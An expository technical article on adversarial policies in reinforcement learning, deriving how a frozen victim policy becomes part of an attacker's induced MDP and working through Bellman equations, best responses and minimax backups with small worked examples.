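# Learning to attack a fixed policy in reinforcement learning: value functions, Bellman equations and knowledge of the victim

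## Background: reinforcement learning with two agents, one of them frozen

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earn more reward. Once the agent is trained and in use, someone can train a second agent solely to make the first one fail. The first agent is then called the victim, the second is called the attacker, and the behaviour the attacker learns is called an adversarial policy.

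Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, trained attackers of this kind against simulated humanoid robots. In one of their games, a runner has to get past a blocker to a finish line. An ordinary blocker stops the runner in 47% of episodes, while the attacker stops it in 86% without ever standing up. The attacker lies on the ground in a twisted posture, and the runner, which senses the positions of its opponent's joints, falls over without being touched. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) credits this work with introducing adversarial policies, though Gleave and colleagues point to a similar set-up in a paper by Behzadan and Munir from the same year, in which an adversarial car confronts autonomous vehicles.

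The runner had finished training before the attacker started, and it did not learn from its falls. Understanding the attacker's problem in this setting requires the standard theory of a single learner and then the theory of two-player games.

### A single agent

The usual model of a single learner is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook, build it from these parts:

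- a set of states $s$, each a full description of the situation at one moment (in the runner's game, roughly the positions and velocities of both bodies);
- a set of actions $a$ open to the agent;
- transition probabilities $T(s' \mid s, a)$, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
- a reward function $R(s, a, s')$, which attaches a number to each such step;
- a probability distribution over starting states.

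The word "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, not on the earlier history. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$.

What the agent tries to make large is the return, the sum of its rewards from time $t$ onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

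The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the value that Gleave and colleagues used, a reward a hundred steps away counts for a little over a third as much as an immediate one. Albrecht and colleagues also interpret $1 - \gamma$ as the probability that the process stops after each step. The agent then adds up its rewards without discounting until the process stops, and the expected total is the same. If no reward exceeds $r_{\max}$ and $\gamma$ is below 1, the return cannot exceed $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so comparing policies makes sense even when the process never ends.

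### Value functions and the Bellman equations

Chance enters both through the transitions and through the policy, so an agent can only aim at a high return on average. Two functions record that average. The state-value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return of an agent that starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. The action-value function, or Q-function, $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return of an agent that starts in $s$, takes action $a$ first, whatever $\pi$ would have chosen, and follows $\pi$ from then on:

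$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\,G_t \mid s_t = s\,\right], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\,G_t \mid s_t = s,\; a_t = a\,\right].$$

Because the return from now on equals the next reward plus $\gamma$ times the return from the next step on, both functions satisfy a recursion. For $V^\pi$ this is the Bellman expectation equation:

$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\left[\,R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^\pi(s')\,\right].$$

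It means that a state is worth the immediate reward plus the discounted worth of wherever the agent lands, averaged over what the agent might do and what the world might do in reply. The version for Q fixes the first action and averages over the rest:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\left[\,R(s,a,s') + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\,Q^\pi(s',a')\,\right].$$

For an MDP with $m$ states, the equation for $V^\pi$ is a system of $m$ linear equations in $m$ unknowns, and it has exactly one solution.

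These equations evaluate a given policy. To describe the best one, replace the average over the agent's own actions by a maximum. This gives the Bellman optimality equations:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\left[\,R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^*(s')\,\right],$$

$$Q^*(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\left[\,R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\,\right].$$

In the first equation, the value of a state is the value of the best available action, assuming the agent keeps choosing the best action afterwards. In the second, the value of an action is its expected reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Both equations still average over the environment's randomness, but they take the maximum over the agent's actions instead of averaging over them.

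A small example from Albrecht and colleagues shows the equations at work. A Mars rover must return to its base. If it drives straight down a steep slope, it arrives half the time (reward +10) and wrecks itself the other half (−10). The long way round passes two sites, A and B. The rover reaches A with probability 0.9 and then B with probability 0.8, at a reward of −1 for each leg, and a failure on either leg strands it for good at −3. From B the drive home is safe and pays +10. (The rover may also turn back at either site, which never helps.) Take $\gamma = 0.95$ and work backwards:

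- $V^*(B) = 10$
- $V^*(A) = 0.8\,(-1 + 0.95 \times 10) + 0.2\,(-3) = 6.2$
- $Q^*(\text{start, long way}) = 0.9\,(-1 + 0.95 \times 6.2) + 0.1\,(-3) \approx 4.1$
- $Q^*(\text{start, slope}) = 0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times (-10) = 0$

The rover should take the long way, and $V^*(\text{start})$ is about 4.1. If the rover instead chose its first action by tossing a fair coin and acted optimally afterwards, the expectation equation would give the start a value of about 2.05.

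With only $V^*$, the rover would still need the transition probabilities to choose which way to turn. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, introduces the Q-function at this point in its explanation. Given $Q^*$, the agent picks the action with the highest value in its current state, and that rule is an optimal policy. Every finite MDP therefore has a deterministic optimal policy.

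Two families of algorithms find these functions. Dynamic programming applies the Bellman equations repeatedly as update rules and needs the full table of transitions and rewards. Temporal-difference learning, such as Q-learning, replaces the sums over $s'$ with transitions the agent has experienced, so it can work when the agent does not know the rules of its environment.

### Two agents

Shapley (1953) introduced the model for two learners in *Stochastic Games*. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, call it the first general dynamic model of a game. In reinforcement learning it is often called a Markov game because it has the same Markov property as an MDP, which is the special case with one player.

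As in Gleave and colleagues' work, $\alpha$ denotes the attacker and $\nu$ the victim. At each step, both players observe the state $s$. The attacker draws an action $a$ from its policy $\pi_\alpha(\cdot \mid s)$, and the victim simultaneously draws an action $b$ from $\pi_\nu(\cdot \mid s)$. The next state follows the probabilities $T(s' \mid s, a, b)$, which now depend on both actions, and each player receives its own reward, $R_\alpha(s,a,b,s')$ or $R_\nu(s,a,b,s')$. Each player's expected return from the start of the game therefore depends on both policies, and is written $U_\alpha(\pi_\alpha, \pi_\nu)$ for the attacker and $U_\nu(\pi_\alpha, \pi_\nu)$ for the victim.

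In a zero-sum game, such as Go or the runner's game, one side's gain is the other's loss, so $R_\alpha = -R_\nu$. A general-sum game puts no restriction on the two reward functions. Driving is general-sum, since two cars can both arrive safely or both crash.

Shapley studied the zero-sum case with finitely many states and actions and some chance of stopping at every step. According to the entry *Stochastic game* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, he showed that such a game always has a value and that each player has an optimal strategy that depends only on the current state. Discounting can replace Shapley's chance of stopping, under the second reading of $\gamma$ above.

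With two players, "optimal" needs an opponent to refer to. A best response is a policy that earns the highest expected return against one given opponent policy. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies in which each is a best response to the other. Formally, for every alternative $\pi'_\alpha$ and $\pi'_\nu$,

$$U_\alpha(\pi'_\alpha, \pi_\nu) \le U_\alpha(\pi_\alpha, \pi_\nu) \quad\text{and}\quad U_\nu(\pi_\alpha, \pi'_\nu) \le U_\nu(\pi_\alpha, \pi_\nu).$$

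In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move with probability one third. Any predictable rule loses to some opponent, so a player may have to randomise to be safe, unlike in an MDP.

Albrecht and colleagues suggest testing whether a pair of policies is an equilibrium by freezing each player in turn, computing the other's best response with an ordinary single-agent algorithm, and checking whether that response earns more than the other's current policy. An attacker who trains against a frozen victim in a zero-sum game carries out half of this test.

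In a two-player zero-sum game, a player who follows an equilibrium policy is guaranteed an expected return of at least the value of the game, whatever the opponent does. Gleave (2020) therefore notes in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* that a victim playing a Nash equilibrium would not be exploitable.

General-sum games lack this protection, as the textbook game Chicken shows. Two vehicles are on a collision course, and each driver can stay on course or leave. If one stays and the other leaves, the one who stays gets 7 and the other gets 2. If both stay, both get 0; if both leave, both get 6. "You stay, I leave" is an equilibrium, because the driver who leaves would only lose by staying. But an equilibrium rules out only deviations that benefit the player who makes them, so a driver who wants to hurt the other can still stay. That driver then loses 2, and the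 other loses 7.

Gleave and colleagues chose zero-sum games partly because, they observe, even the optimal policy may be exploitable in a setting like driving. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (2022) adds that victims from positive-sum games, where both sides can gain, may have learned to cooperate in ways an attacker can exploit. A successful attack in a zero-sum game is therefore stronger evidence of a flaw in the victim's policy.

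### Self-play and what people expected of it

The victims in the runner's game learned through self-play, in which an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself or its opponent. The runner and blocker trained as a pair, each against randomly chosen old versions of the other, for between 680 and 1,360 million time steps.

There is good reason to expect self-play to produce robust policies. If the runner has a weakness, the blocker earns reward by finding it, and the runner loses reward until it fixes the weakness. The blocker then searches for another. If training reaches a point where neither side can gain by changing its own policy, the two policies form a Nash equilibrium, which in a zero-sum game provides the guarantee just described. Self-play had also succeeded in practice. Gleave cites AlphaGo, which beat world champions at Go, and OpenAI Five, which beat a professional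 team at the video game Dota 2.

Self-play with neural networks may never settle, or may settle at a local equilibrium, where a player gains nothing from small changes to its strategy but would gain from a very different one. The method also assumes that skill is transitive, meaning that whatever beats a strong player also beats weaker ones. This fails in rock-paper-scissors, where a learner that always switches to the move that beats its latest opponent cycles through the same three moves and never improves. Opponents in self-play also tend to resemble one another, so a billion steps of training can leave some weaknesses undiscovered, probably including the weakness to a blocker that lies down.

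Gleave and colleagues concluded that the victim and its self-play partner were not in a global Nash equilibrium, since the victim wins less often against the attacker than against that partner. The attackers needed 20 million time steps of training, less than 3% of what the victims had.

### Why assume that the victim stands still

The victim's policy $\pi_\nu$ was fixed throughout those 20 million steps, meaning that its action probabilities did not change. The victim may still draw its actions at random, so they are not necessarily predictable.

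Gleave and colleagues defend the assumption of a frozen victim by arguing that developers commonly train a model and then deploy it with static weights. Where safety is critical, they write, it is standard practice to validate a model and then freeze it so that retraining cannot introduce new faults. They cite no regulation or industry standard for this, so the claim is best read as a description of engineering habit. Other papers make the same assumption. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) calls the fixed, pre-trained victim a common assumption of this research and gives autonomous vehicles as the motivation. *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness of Multi-agent Autonomous Driving* (2021) freezes its driving policies on the grounds that cars on real roads would run with fixed weights.

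If developers release new versions of the victim, the assumption that its policy is frozen holds for one version at a time. This is enough if the attacker can finish training before the next release. The assumption also suits a developer who attacks a release candidate to find its faults, which Gleave recommends for safety-critical policies.

Freezing the victim's policy prevents new faults, but it also preserves any existing fault for as long as an attacker searches for it. The attacker can lose a hundred thousand games during the search, and the victim learns nothing from them.

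Everything so far concerns a victim that has finished training. Other attacks, usually called poisoning, interfere while the victim is still learning. *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) describes an attacker who scrambles the victim's perception of states during training. The victim records transitions between states that it was never in, forms a false picture of how the world responds to its actions, and learns the policy that would be optimal if the picture were true. This attacker makes the victim learn a bad $\pi_\nu$, whereas the attacker who lies down in front of the runner takes $\pi_\nu$ as given and looks for states in which it already goes wrong.

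## How a fixed victim becomes part of the attacker's environment

When the victim's policy is fixed, the victim draws its action in each state from probabilities that never change. The attacker can therefore treat the victim's action like any other source of chance, such as a foot slipping on the ground. *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (He, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2016) describes the opponent as becoming "part of the world". This leaves a decision process with one agent, called the induced MDP.

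### Averaging over the victim's action

Suppose the game is in state $s$ and the attacker chooses $a$. The victim chooses $b$ with probability $\pi_\nu(b \mid s)$, and the game then moves to $s'$ with probability $T(s' \mid s,a,b)$. Multiplying the two gives the chance that both happen, and adding over all the victim's actions gives the chance of reaching $s'$ at all:

$$T_\alpha(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_b \pi_\nu(b \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s,a,b).$$

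For any given $s$ and $a$, these probabilities add up to one over the possible next states, so $T_\alpha$ is an ordinary transition function. The attacker's reward needs the matching average, over both the victim's action and the next state:

$$r_\alpha(s,a) = \sum_b \pi_\nu(b \mid s) \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a,b)\, R_\alpha(s,a,b,s').$$

The states, the attacker's actions, the discount factor and the starting distribution stay as they were in the game.

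In an invented example from the runner's game, the blocker lies down, and the runner sprints or walks with probability one half each. A sprinting runner falls with probability 0.8 and a walking one with probability 0.2. The runner's decision no longer appears in the induced MDP, where the action "lie down" leads to a fallen runner with probability $0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.5$.

The attacker loses nothing by this simplification. Ma, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *SUB-PLAY*, prove a version of the result by writing out the probability of a whole episode. When both players see the full state, it is

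$$P(s_0) \prod_t \pi_\alpha(a_t \mid s_t)\, \pi_\nu(b_t \mid s_t)\, T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t,b_t).$$

During the attack, only the factors $\pi_\alpha(a_t \mid s_t)$ change. Summing over the victim's actions turns the other factors into $T_\alpha$, so states and attacker actions follow the same probabilities in the induced MDP as in the game. Every attacker policy therefore has the same expected return in both, $U_\alpha(\pi_\alpha, \pi_\nu)$. Finding a best response to fixed opponents thus amounts to solving an MDP, as Farina (2024) observes in the lecture notes *Markov (aka stochastic) games*.

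### Rewards that depend on the next state

Gleave and colleagues state the same reduction without any sums:

$$T_\alpha(s,a) = T(s,a,b), \qquad R'_\alpha(s,a,s') = R_\alpha(s,a,b,s'), \qquad b \sim \pi_\nu(\cdot \mid s).$$

The action $b$ appears only on the right-hand sides of the equations, so they make most sense as instructions for a simulator, which draws the victim's action once and uses it for both the transition and the reward.

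Someone who wants $R'_\alpha(s,a,s')$ as an ordinary function, with no draw in it, has to average over $b$. It is tempting to weight each $b$ by $\pi_\nu(b \mid s)$, but the next state carries information about what the victim did. The correct weights come from Bayes' rule:

$$R'_\alpha(s,a,s') = \sum_b P(b \mid s,a,s')\, R_\alpha(s,a,b,s'), \qquad P(b \mid s,a,s') = \frac{\pi_\nu(b \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s,a,b)}{T_\alpha(s' \mid s,a)}.$$

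Suppose the blocker earns 1 if the runner falls while sprinting and 0 otherwise. The runner sprints and falls with probability $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$, so the expected reward is 0.4. Half of all attempts end in a fall, and 80% of those falls come from sprinting, so the reward for "fallen" should be 0.8, which gives the same expected reward, $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$. Weighting by $\pi_\nu$ alone would set the reward for "fallen" to 0.5 and give an expected reward of 0.25.

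He and colleagues make this mistake in a published paper, where they define the single-agent reward $R(s,a,s')$ by averaging with weights from the opponent's policy alone. Their later equation for the Q-function weights rewards and transitions together and is correct. The mistake should not have affected their experiments, because Q-learning uses the rewards the agent actually receives, each already paired with the right next state. Dynamic programming on a tabular version of the induced MDP built from the faulty definition could give wrong values.

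The error can arise only if the reward depends on both the victim's action and the next state. If the next state alone determines the reward, there is no need to average over the victim's actions. Gleave and colleagues, for example, reward their attacker only at the end of an episode, based on whether it won, so the outcome determines the reward. If the reward doesn't depend on the next state, as in Farina's notes, weighting by $\pi_\nu$ gives the correct expected reward.

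### What the reduction requires

The victim's action probabilities must depend only on the current state, and Farina calls such a policy stationary. If the probabilities also depend on time, adding the time to the state makes the policy stationary again. If they depend on earlier events that the state leaves out, the same state and attacker action can lead to different probabilities for the next state, so no single number $T_\alpha(s' \mid s,a)$ exists.

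In a small soccer game, He and colleagues measured how much a related omission lowered a learner's score. The opponent picked an attacking or a defending style at random before each match. An ordinary Q-learner that treated this opponent as part of the world averaged 0.811 points a game against the attacking style, compared with 0.897 for a learner trained on that style alone. In three of Gleave and colleagues' four games, the victims are LSTMs, neural networks that carry a memory from step to step, so the formula $\pi_\nu(\cdot \mid s)$ does not strictly describe them unless $s$ includes that memory. The runner, the victim in the fourth game, has no such memory.

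The attacker must also observe the state. Ma and colleagues study attackers whose view of the victims is incomplete because of obstacles, distance or areas they cannot enter. Freezing the victims' policies still removes the victims' decisions from the problem, but the remaining problem is partially observable, so the attackers have to act without knowing which state they are in. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) largely avoids this difficulty by assuming that the attacker sees the victim's observations as well as its own.

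The victim must not learn during the attack. If $\pi_\nu$ changes, $T_\alpha$ changes with it, and the attacker's old experience comes from a different problem than the one it now faces. He et al. consider fixed opponents often unrealistic, and mention players who disguise their strategy at first and players who turn defensive once they are ahead. The second example is less convincing, because "defend when ahead" is a fixed policy as long as the state includes the score. Ma et al. note that a robot or drone that keeps experimenting after deployment may break or crash, which is a practical reason to expect physical machines to have frozen policies.

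A small change in the victim's policy changes the attacker's transition probabilities only slightly at each step. *Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) proves the corresponding result for the victim, whose transition probabilities come from averaging over the attacker's actions. When the attacker's policy changes, those probabilities change by no more than the policy does. The same argument works with the roles swapped. If the victim's action probabilities in a state shift by at most $\varepsilon$ (half the sum of the absolute changes), the attacker's transition probabilities from that state also shift by at most $\varepsilon$. Over a long game, however, small shifts can add up to a large change in the return.

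Finally, the two players must choose their actions independently given the state. Liu and colleagues assume this by defining the joint policy as the product of the players' separate policies. Suppose instead that both players in rock-paper-scissors see a coin toss that the state omits. The victim plays rock on heads and scissors on tails. An attacker who ignores the coin faces each move half the time, and the best reply is rock, which wins half the rounds and ties the rest. An attacker who uses the coin can play paper on heads and rock on tails, and wins every round. Including the coin in the state restores the reduction.

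If the victim sees the attacker's action before choosing its own, its policy is $\pi_\nu(b \mid s,a)$, and substituting this into the sum for $T_\alpha$ still gives an MDP.

### Games played in turns

In Go, the victim always sees the attacker's move before replying. The simplest treatment is to count the attacker's move and the victim's reply as one step. Let $\tilde{s}$ be the position after the attacker's move. Only one player acts at a time, so $T$ needs only one action, and

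$$T_\alpha(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_{\tilde{s}} T(\tilde{s} \mid s,a) \sum_b \pi_\nu(b \mid \tilde{s})\, T(s' \mid \tilde{s}, b).$$

The attacker now sees only positions where it is its turn to move. Its reward for each step is what it earns from its own move plus what it earns from the victim's reply. If the original game discounts each move by $\gamma$, the reward from the reply is multiplied by $\gamma$ and the value of the next state by $\gamma^2$. If the attacker's move ends the game, there is no reply to average over.

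The rules of Go are deterministic, so $s$ and $a$ determine $\tilde{s}$, and all the randomness in the attacker's problem comes from the victim. If the victim always makes the same move in the same position, the problem has no randomness, and a sequence of moves that wins once will win every time.

### Why the attacker has no need to randomise

Because the attacker faces an MDP, a standard result guarantees that, with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1, some best response is deterministic and stationary, meaning that it always picks the same action in a given state. Randomising does not help, because the value of a randomised choice is a weighted average of the values of the individual actions and so cannot exceed the largest of them. Remembering earlier play does not help either, because the current state already contains everything that affects the future.

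Rock-paper-scissors is the smallest example. A win pays 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. Suppose the victim plays rock 40% of the time, and paper and scissors 30% each. The induced MDP has a single state, and the attacker's three actions have these expected rewards:

- rock: $0.4 \times 0 + 0.3 \times (-1) + 0.3 \times 1 = 0$
- paper: $0.4 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.1$
- scissors: $0.4 \times (-1) + 0.3 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0 = -0.1$

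The best response is to play paper in every round, which earns an average of 0.1 per round. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the expected discounted return is $0.1/(1-0.99) = 10$. Mixing in any other move lowers the average, and the equilibrium policy, which plays each move with probability one third, earns an average of 0.

In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent that could adapt would answer constant paper with scissors, so equilibrium play, unlike a best response, may need randomness. Farina cites 1964 results by Fink and by Takahashi that every finite discounted Markov game has a Nash equilibrium in stationary policies, though these policies may be random. Randomness is largely unnecessary when players take turns. Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, notes that games such as backgammon and tic-tac-toe always have a deterministic policy that does no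 worse than the best random one, because a player does not have to guess the opponent's current move.

Littman also ran an early version of the attack this reduction makes possible. He trained four players for a simple soccer game on a grid of 20 squares, in which both sides move at once. Two learned by ordinary Q-learning and two by minimax-Q, a variant that looks for the policy, randomized if necessary, that does best against the worst possible opponent. He then froze each player as a "champion" and trained a "challenger" against it by Q-learning.

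Neither Q-learning champion scored a goal against its challenger, although one had looked like the strongest of the four champions, winning 99.5% of its games against a random opponent and 76.3% against a hand-written program. In this game every deterministic attack has a perfect defence, and the challengers had a million steps to find one against an opponent that could not change its play. The two minimax-Q champions won 35.0% and 37.5% of their games against their challengers. A fully trained minimax player should have broken even, and Littman attributes the shortfall to stopping training too early.

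### Known rules, unknown dynamics

Littman's challengers had to learn by playing, although the rules of the game are simple. Gleave and colleagues give the general reason, which is that even an attacker that knows the game's transition function $T$ cannot compute $T_\alpha$ without the victim's policy $\pi_\nu$. A black-box attacker does not know $\pi_\nu$, so it cannot use dynamic programming and has to learn from experience.

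In Go, an attacker that doesn't know the victim's policy is uncertain about the transitions, because it knows what each reply would do to the board but not how likely the victim is to choose it. In rock-paper-scissors, only the reward is uncertain. *Model Selection for Average Reward RL with Application to Utility Maximization* (2024) extends this to repeated games against an opponent that reacts to the learner's last few actions. Those actions are the state, so the learner knows exactly which state comes next, and the opponent's unknown policy affects only the payoffs.

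An attacker that cannot calculate $T_\alpha$ can still sample from it by playing against the victim. Each time the attacker takes action $a$ in state $s$, the victim draws an action from $\pi_\nu$, and the resulting next state is a sample from $T_\alpha(\cdot \mid s,a)$. The attacker can run Q-learning on these samples without knowing the victim's action probabilities or even which action the victim took.

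An attacker who learns only by playing the victim needs many games. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the payoff from paper varies from round to round with a standard deviation of about 0.83. After about 280 rounds of paper, the standard error of the average is still 0.05, so the true advantage of 0.1 is only two standard errors above zero. An attacker who could read the victim's 40/30/30 probabilities from its network could calculate that advantage before the first round.

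## The attacker's value functions and Bellman equations

When the victim's policy is fixed, the attacker faces an ordinary MDP, so the single-agent Bellman equations apply with $T_\alpha$ and $r_\alpha$ as the transitions and rewards. An attacker that only wants to win can use these equations unchanged. They can also be written with the victim's action $b$ explicit, rather than averaged over at the start. This longer form makes it possible to compare a fixed victim with a perfect opponent and to reuse experience from one victim against another.

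### Two Q-functions

Let $V^{\pi_\alpha}(s)$ be the attacker's expected return from state $s$ when the attacker follows $\pi_\alpha$ and the victim follows $\pi_\nu$. The value also depends on $\pi_\nu$, but the notation omits it because the victim's policy is fixed.

The own-action Q-function, $Q^{\pi_\alpha}(s,a)$, is the attacker's expected return if it takes action $a$ now and follows $\pi_\alpha$ afterwards, while the victim follows $\pi_\nu$. The joint-action Q-function, $Q^{\pi_\alpha}(s,a,b)$, also fixes the victim's current action, $b$. If the victim never takes $b$ in $s$, the function gives the attacker's expected return after a single departure from $\pi_\nu$.

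Given both actions, only the game's own randomness remains. Averaging over the victim's action then gives the own-action function, and averaging over the attacker's action gives the state value:

$$Q^{\pi_\alpha}(s,a,b) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a,b)\left[R_\alpha(s,a,b,s') + \gamma V^{\pi_\alpha}(s')\right],$$

$$Q^{\pi_\alpha}(s,a) = \sum_b \pi_\nu(b \mid s)\, Q^{\pi_\alpha}(s,a,b), \qquad V^{\pi_\alpha}(s) = \sum_a \pi_\alpha(a \mid s)\, Q^{\pi_\alpha}(s,a).$$

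These are the attacker's expectation equations. A best response replaces the average over the attacker's own actions with a maximum, $V^*(s) = \max_a Q^*(s,a)$, which gives the optimality equations:

$$Q^*(s,a) = r_\alpha(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T_\alpha(s' \mid s,a) \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a'),$$

$$Q^*(s,a,b) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a,b)\left[R_\alpha(s,a,b,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} \sum_{b'} \pi_\nu(b' \mid s')\, Q^*(s',a',b')\right].$$

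In the joint-action version, the maximum must be outside the sum over $b'$ because the attacker chooses $a'$ before it knows the victim's action. Moving the maximum inside the sum would give the value for an attacker that sees the victim's action first, which is at least as large and usually larger.

Anyone who knows $\pi_\nu$ can compute $Q(s,a)$ from $Q(s,a,b)$. The reverse is impossible, since many different joint-action tables have the same average.

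### A game with two states

A small invented game illustrates these functions. It starts in state X and may move to state Y. The attacker chooses "strike" or "wait", and the victim simultaneously chooses $r$ or $l$. A strike succeeds only if the victim plays $r$.

| State | Attacker | Victim plays $r$ | Victim plays $l$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | strike | attacker gets 1, game ends | attacker gets 0, game ends |
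| X | wait | game stays in X | game moves to Y |
| Y | strike | attacker gets 1, game ends | attacker gets 0, game ends |
| Y | wait | attacker gets 0, game ends | attacker gets 0, game ends |

The victim plays $r$ with probability 0.2 in X and 0.9 in Y, and $\gamma = 0.9$. In Y, striking is worth 0.9 and waiting is worth nothing, so $V^*(Y) = 0.9$. In X, striking is worth 0.2. Waiting leads to Y with probability 0.8 and back to X with probability 0.2. If waiting is the better choice in X, then $V^*(X) = Q^*(X,\text{wait})$, and

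$$Q^*(X,\text{wait}) = 0.9\left[0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times Q^*(X,\text{wait})\right] = \frac{0.648}{0.82} \approx 0.79.$$

Since 0.79 exceeds 0.2, waiting is indeed better. The best response is to wait in X until the game reaches Y, and then strike.

The 0.79 is the average of the joint-action values over the victim's two actions, with weights 0.8 for $l$ and 0.2 for $r$. Waiting is worth $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$ if the victim plays $l$ and $0.9 \times 0.79 \approx 0.71$ if it plays $r$. An attacker that could see the victim's action before choosing would strike in X whenever the victim played $r$, and its value in X would rise to about 0.85.

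### Why repeated updates reach the right values

In the two-state game one can solve the equations by hand. In larger games, value iteration starts from any table of guesses and applies the right-hand side of the optimality equation over and over. For a table $q(s,a)$, one such sweep produces

$$(Hq)(s,a) = r_\alpha(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T_\alpha(s' \mid s,a) \max_{a'} q(s',a').$$

A table solves the optimality equation if and only if $H$ leaves it unchanged. To show that there is only one such table and that the sweeps converge to it, we measure the distance between two tables by the largest absolute difference between corresponding entries, $\lVert q_1 - q_2 \rVert = \max_{s,a} |q_1(s,a) - q_2(s,a)|$.

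If two tables differ by at most $d$ in every entry, their maxima in any given state also differ by at most $d$. The best action under $q_1$ loses at most $d$ when its value comes from $q_2$ instead, so the maximum of $q_2$ is at least the maximum of $q_1$ minus $d$, and the same holds with the tables swapped. The rewards cancel, and therefore

$$\left|(Hq_1)(s,a) - (Hq_2)(s,a)\right| \le \gamma \sum_{s'} T_\alpha(s' \mid s,a) \left|\max_{a'} q_1(s',a') - \max_{a'} q_2(s',a')\right| \le \gamma \lVert q_1 - q_2 \rVert.$$

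The last step holds because the probabilities $T_\alpha$ add up to one. An operator that multiplies every distance by at most $\gamma < 1$ is called a $\gamma$-contraction. It would bring two different solutions closer together, but applying it leaves each solution unchanged, so there is only one solution. Value iteration converges to it from any start. With $\gamma = 0.9$, 44 sweeps reduce the largest error at least a hundredfold. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the same guarantee takes 459 sweeps.

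Starting from zeros in the two-state game, successive sweeps give $Q(X,\text{wait})$ values of 0, 0.684, 0.771, 0.787 and 0.790. Later sweeps each multiply the error by 0.18, much less than the guaranteed factor of 0.9, because only a fifth of the waits lead back to the state whose value is still wrong.

Gallego, Naveiro and Rios Insua (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning under Threats*, prove the contraction for both the own-action and the joint-action equation. Their learner is a defender with beliefs about what its adversary will do, but the same mathematics applies to an attacker. The proof doesn't require those beliefs to be true, so an attacker with a wrong model of $\pi_\nu$ converges just as reliably, but to the values for the victim it has modeled rather than the real one.

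### Three assumptions about the victim

The rule that turns the Q-values in a state into the value of that state is called a backup. Averaging over the victim's policy is one choice. Two others also start from $Q(s,a,b)$, but they make no use of $\pi_\nu$:

$$\text{averaging:}\quad V(s) = \max_a \sum_b \pi_\nu(b \mid s)\, Q(s,a,b)$$

$$\text{minimax:}\quad V(s) = \max_p \min_b \sum_a p(a)\, Q(s,a,b)$$

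$$\text{optimistic:}\quad V(s) = \max_a \max_b Q(s,a,b)$$

In the minimax backup, $p$ ranges over all the ways the attacker could randomise among its actions. All three backups give contractions, because taking an average, a maximum or a minimum cannot increase the largest difference between two tables.

Averaging assumes that the victim will keep playing $\pi_\nu$. Chang and Kaelbling (2001) describe work that calls learners of this kind "rational". These learners learn a best response to the opponent's strategy even if that strategy is not part of an equilibrium.

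**Minimax**, which goes back to Shapley, assumes that the victim will always do whatever hurts the attacker most. Littman's minimax-Q turns it into a learning rule. After each step, the learner updates one entry of its joint-action table,

$$Q(s,a,b) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,Q(s,a,b) + \eta\left[r + \gamma V(s')\right],$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, and then recomputes $V(s)$. To guarantee itself an expected return of $v$ in state $s$, the learner needs probabilities $p(a)$ for which $\sum_a p(a)\,Q(s,a,b) \ge v$ whatever $b$ the opponent picks. Finding the largest possible $v$ is a linear programming problem, and minimax-Q solves one at every step. If the players take turns, the linear program is unnecessary, because $\max_a \min_b Q(s,a,b)$ gives the same value.

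Minimax-Q records what the victim does but not how often. Its correct values are therefore the same for every victim, so it cannot learn that this victim has a weakness.

In the two-state game, the attacker earns nothing against a victim that always plays $l$. The attacker's rewards are never negative, so the minimax value is 0 in both states. Every attacker policy guarantees at least this value, including one that strikes at once and one that never strikes. Minimax learning therefore does not rank the policy that would earn 0.79 above any other, and the learner's return against the real victim depends on how it breaks ties.

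Learning the minimax table first and only then averaging it over the victim's policy $\pi_\nu$ does not fix this. In X, striking would have value $0.2 \times 1 = 0.2$. Waiting would have value 0, because the table is computed for a victim that plays perfectly in Y. The attacker would therefore strike immediately and get an expected return of 0.2. To find the better plan, it must also use the victim's probabilities when computing the value of every later state.

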